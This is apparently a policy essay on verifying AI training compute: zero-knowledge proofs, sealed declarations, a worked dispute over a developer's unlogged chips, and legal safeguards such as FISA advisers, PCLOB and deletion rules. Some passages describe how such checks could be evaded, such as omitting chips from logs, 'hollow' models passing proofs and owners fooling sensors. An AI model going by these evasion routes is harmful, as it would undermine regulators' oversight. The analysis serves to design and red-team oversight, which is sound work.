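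A developer could similarly use mathematics to prove that a hidden total is below a limit. Proofs this simple are fast, and some cryptocurrencies rely on them. Proving that the total came from a real training run is much harder. In 2024, a leading method needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger, and its training takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

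With such a proof, the regulator does not have to trust a chip maker or an official to do the calculation. But the proof covers only what the developer puts into it, so a developer could leave half its chips out of the log and still produce a valid but misleading proof. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that existing protocols for proving training depend on the operator's cooperation, and that a "hollow" model can use few resources to pass proofs meant to show how a company is running a model.

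### Sealed declarations

Cryptographic escrow addresses a different problem, which is when to reveal sensitive records. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme designed with North Korea in mind. A country giving up nuclear weapons may not want to hand over a full list of its sites on the first day, because an attacker could also use it. If the country waits, the other side may suspect that it has changed the list. Under the scheme, the country commits to a complete encrypted declaration at the start, then opens it one part at a time as inspectors check each part.

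An AI developer could do the same with its daily records. It would give the regulator a fingerprint of each file and keep the file itself, so the regulator would hold nothing worth stealing. If the developer later had to disclose a file, the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it.

The regulator has to trust that the records were true and complete when the developer sealed them. The developer could also refuse to open them. Everyone would see the refusal, but somebody would still have to punish it. The cryptography is well established and requires little computation, but a company or a state might not open a file that incriminated it.

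### One disputed training run

Suppose a law requires a licence for training runs above 2 × 10^26 operations. A developer with 100,000 registered chips declares that it will train a trillion-parameter model without a licence. It says it will use 35,000 chips for 100 days, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, while the other 65,000 chips serve customers. Each chip can do about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the run would exceed the limit if it used about 58,000 chips.

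The regulator therefore needs to know what the other chips were doing, or at least that enough of them were doing something else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes private compute accounting, in which the developer accounts for all its chips without showing anyone the jobs they ran.

1. **Declaration.** The developer reports the planned size of the run and the number of chips. Each day it sends the regulator fingerprints of its job logs and of readings from power sensors attached to the chips. It keeps the records.
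2. **Check.** After 100 days, an agreed program on a trusted cluster reads the job logs, repeats a random sample of the work and adds everything up. It reports that 25,000 chips have no logs. If they had all joined the run, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^26, which is over the limit.
3. **Dispute.** The developer says a cooling fault kept those chips switched off. The regulator asks a judge for the sealed sensor readings, which show how hard a chip was working but not the code or data it was using. The judge hears both sides and allows a random sample of 20 chips, with the rest to follow only if the sample contradicts the company.
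4. **Inspection.** The readings match their fingerprints, and they show that four of the 20 chips were running. The regulator opens the rest and finds that 5,000 were running in all.
5. **Decision.** Even if all 5,000 were secretly training the model, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^26. The developer has made a false statement, for which a separate body fines it, but there is no ground for blocking the model.

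| Step | Company learns | Inspector learns | Court learns | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The limit and the agreed checking program | Planned size, number of chips, fingerprints | Nothing | That a declaration exists |
| Check | The result | That 25,000 chips are unexplained | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dispute | The inspector's evidence | The company's explanation | Both sides' arguments and which records the inspector wants | That a case exists |
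| Inspection | Which records the inspector opened | Power readings for 20 chips, then for 25,000 | What the inspector opened and found | Nothing |
| Decision | The penalty and the reasons | The penalty and the reasons | The outcome, and more if the company appeals | The company's name, the violation and the fine |

A sample of 20 random chips was enough because a fifth of the chips were running, so the chance that all 20 would be idle was 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. The inspector did not need to know what the 5,000 chips were doing, because even the worst case was legal. If it had not been, the judge would have had to consider a harder request, to inspect the jobs themselves.

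This procedure covers only declared chips, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared ones as a separate task. They also expect that, until research makes substantial progress, determined states could get around both the chip-based checks and the external sensors. The fingerprints and the judge in this example are available now, but sensors that a hostile owner cannot fool are still unavailable.

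### Purpose limits, police access and deletion

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what American agencies may do with records about people. Starr (2026), in *Guardrails for Democracy*, argues that laws passed in response to President Nixon's abuses created norms that both parties observed for nearly half a century. But the Act lets agencies share records for "routine uses" that they define themselves and when law enforcement requests them. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act*, says the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

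Tax records have stronger protection, but even that failed in 2025. That August the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 people. In November a federal judge found that this had probably been illegal and blocked further sharing, but by then immigration authorities had held the addresses for three months.

Germany's motorway toll for lorries shows that a ban on police access can hold. The law forbids any other use of the toll data and bars the police from seizing it. In 2013 police were hunting a driver who had been shooting at other vehicles on motorways for years. They set up their own number-plate readers instead of using the toll records, and caught him. The ban made a serious investigation slower and more expensive, which is a drawback of keeping monitoring narrow. By contrast, no such statute backed Singapore's promise about its COVID-19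 data when the police wanted the records.

Deletion dates protect people even from officials who ignore the law, if every copy is gone before those officials take office. The usual obstacle is that someone still wants the records, sometimes for a good reason. After Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, the surveillance court had to consider whether the agency could keep the records it already had, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. The developer could delete the training run's sensor readings once the time for an inspection and any appeal had passed.

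### The surveillance court's outside advisers

A judge who hears only from the government may approve too much. Since 2015 the surveillance court has had to appoint an outside adviser (an amicus curiae) when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. For a study in the *Yale Law Journal*, Chin interviewed six of these advisers, two former judges of the court and three former senior government lawyers. The advisers had not substantially interfered with timely intelligence collection, which removes one objection to having them. But on the available record, their impact had been limited.

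PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) notes that Congress now requires advisers to take part in every annual review of the programme. But Goitein told Congress in January that the 2024 reform limited the issues advisers may address and favoured former government personnel for the role. She added that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases.

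According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the advisers in the 2025 review argued about the scope of a limit on the FBI's reasons for searching collected messages. The 2024 law had restricted searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, but it was unclear whether the restriction covered messages collected under older approvals. The FBI's revised rules applied it to all of those messages.

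An adviser can challenge the government's legal argument but still depends on the government for the facts. No adviser could have told the court how many searches the FBI made with its filtering tool, because the FBI was not counting them. A judge in a compute dispute would therefore need a technical adviser who could examine the sealed evidence directly.

### A watchdog without a quorum

PCLOB, the privacy board whose members can read classified files, needs three of its five members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could then not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* gave the example of a multi-year study of facial recognition at airports, which the board could not issue at the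 time.

Williams said the agency was still "open for business" and had worked without a quorum before, most recently from 2021 to 2022. The board's later record partly supports her. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a staff report criticising the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats as lacking rigour and clarity. But the board no longer had anyone who could dissent, as Williams had done in 2023.

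Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Felten had also helped design the escrow scheme for North Korea. In May 2025 a district judge ruled for them. According to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), the court accepted that the law did not expressly stop the President from firing members, but thought that such a power conflicted with the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling during the appeal. It later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided another case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

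The Supreme Court's 2026 *Slaughter* decision held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In mid-November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect PCLOB. Days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that an appeals panel was considering removals at two small boards, so the decision's effect on such boards may not be fully settled. In late November, Williams was the only member named on PCLOB's news page.

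Fixed terms would give the members of a new American AI commission little protection from a president who wanted to remove them.

### Expiry dates, publication and whistleblowers

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* says that every renewal of Section 702 has included a new expiry date, and that Congress has generally used the renewals to change the law. But when the law expired this year, the surveillance continued under existing court approvals. An AI monitoring law could avoid this by ending every authorisation on the day the law expires.

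Public reporting has depended heavily on the government's willingness to comply. ODNI (2025) published the surveillance court's March 2025 opinion that September, within the legal limit of 180 days. A year later it missed the deadline for the next opinion, which was 72 days overdue when EPIC sued. Even a court order may not be enough to get records on time. The Cato Institute (2026), which is suing for records of the FBI's violations, says the bureau missed a court-ordered April deadline to process 28 pages. A stronger rule would let the surveillance court publish its own summary if the government was late.

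Whistleblowers can reveal what official reports leave out, if enough people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, private channels, which protect secrets but leave the whistleblower dependent on whoever receives the report. In American agencies, the recipient is often an inspector general. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An AI law should therefore let employees choose among several recipients, at least one of them outside the executive branch.

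### Separating the power to see from the power to stop

Some technical checks could also be used for enforcement. A chip that counts its own operations could be designed to stop running at a set limit, so whoever controlled the counter could switch off a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

When a shutdown needs the agreement of several keyholders, the number of keyholders matters less than who can remove them. Suppose three out of five must agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to improper pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single keyholder. If one president can appoint and dismiss all five, they will probably give in together, and the risk returns to nearly 10 per cent.

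In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, could house a body that only observes. The President cannot dismiss the agency's head, but Congress can, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The agency could therefore check AI developers and report its findings, but a different body would have to hold the power to block a model.

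### What would survive a hostile government

A government cannot misuse records that its regulator never received or that have already been deleted. If the regulator holds only fingerprints and yes-or-no answers, an official looking for dissidents will find nothing useful. A key held by a foreign partner is also fairly safe, and one held by a judge is safer than one held by an official whom the President can fire. Purpose limits, advisory boards and reporting duties are much weaker on their own, because each depends on the government to obey or on a lawsuit that may take years.

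Good technical limits can be removed, but they can make abuse more visible even when they do not prevent it. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from new users in Britain after the government there secretly ordered it to provide access. Users could see that the feature was gone, and the order soon became public. If Apple had never offered the encryption, the government could have demanded users' files from Apple, and they might never have known. An AI developer could face a similar order to keep its sealed records longer or to accept a new checking program.

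Limiting the information a monitoring system collects also does not guarantee that the rule it enforces is fair. A hostile government could set the compute limit just below what a disfavoured company needed, and even the most private check would enforce that limit. Only the legislature, the courts and the voters can do much about that.

### Trials that would settle part of the question

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for "red teaming", in which hired attackers try to defeat a system. A useful trial would have two teams of attackers. One would receive everything an inspector receives and try to work out the developer's secrets, such as its training data or its customers. The other would own the machines and try to get a false "below the limit" result. If 60 serious and varied attempts all failed, the organisers could be about 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed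 less than 5 per cent of the time. Renting 1,000 chips for a month at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.4 million, so computing costs are not a good reason to skip the trial.

The legal limits need to be tested separately. In an unannounced test, officials from other agencies could send the regulator improper requests for data, and an outside auditor could count how many succeeded. The auditor could also search the backups for records that the regulator should have deleted.

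Drills cannot show what officials would do under a president prepared to dismiss them. The best evidence will come from real disputes, including EPIC's lawsuit. If a judge orders the government to publish the surveillance court's opinion and it promptly complies, publication duties will look stronger than they did in 2026. If it refuses, legislators would be unwise to rely on such duties for AI.
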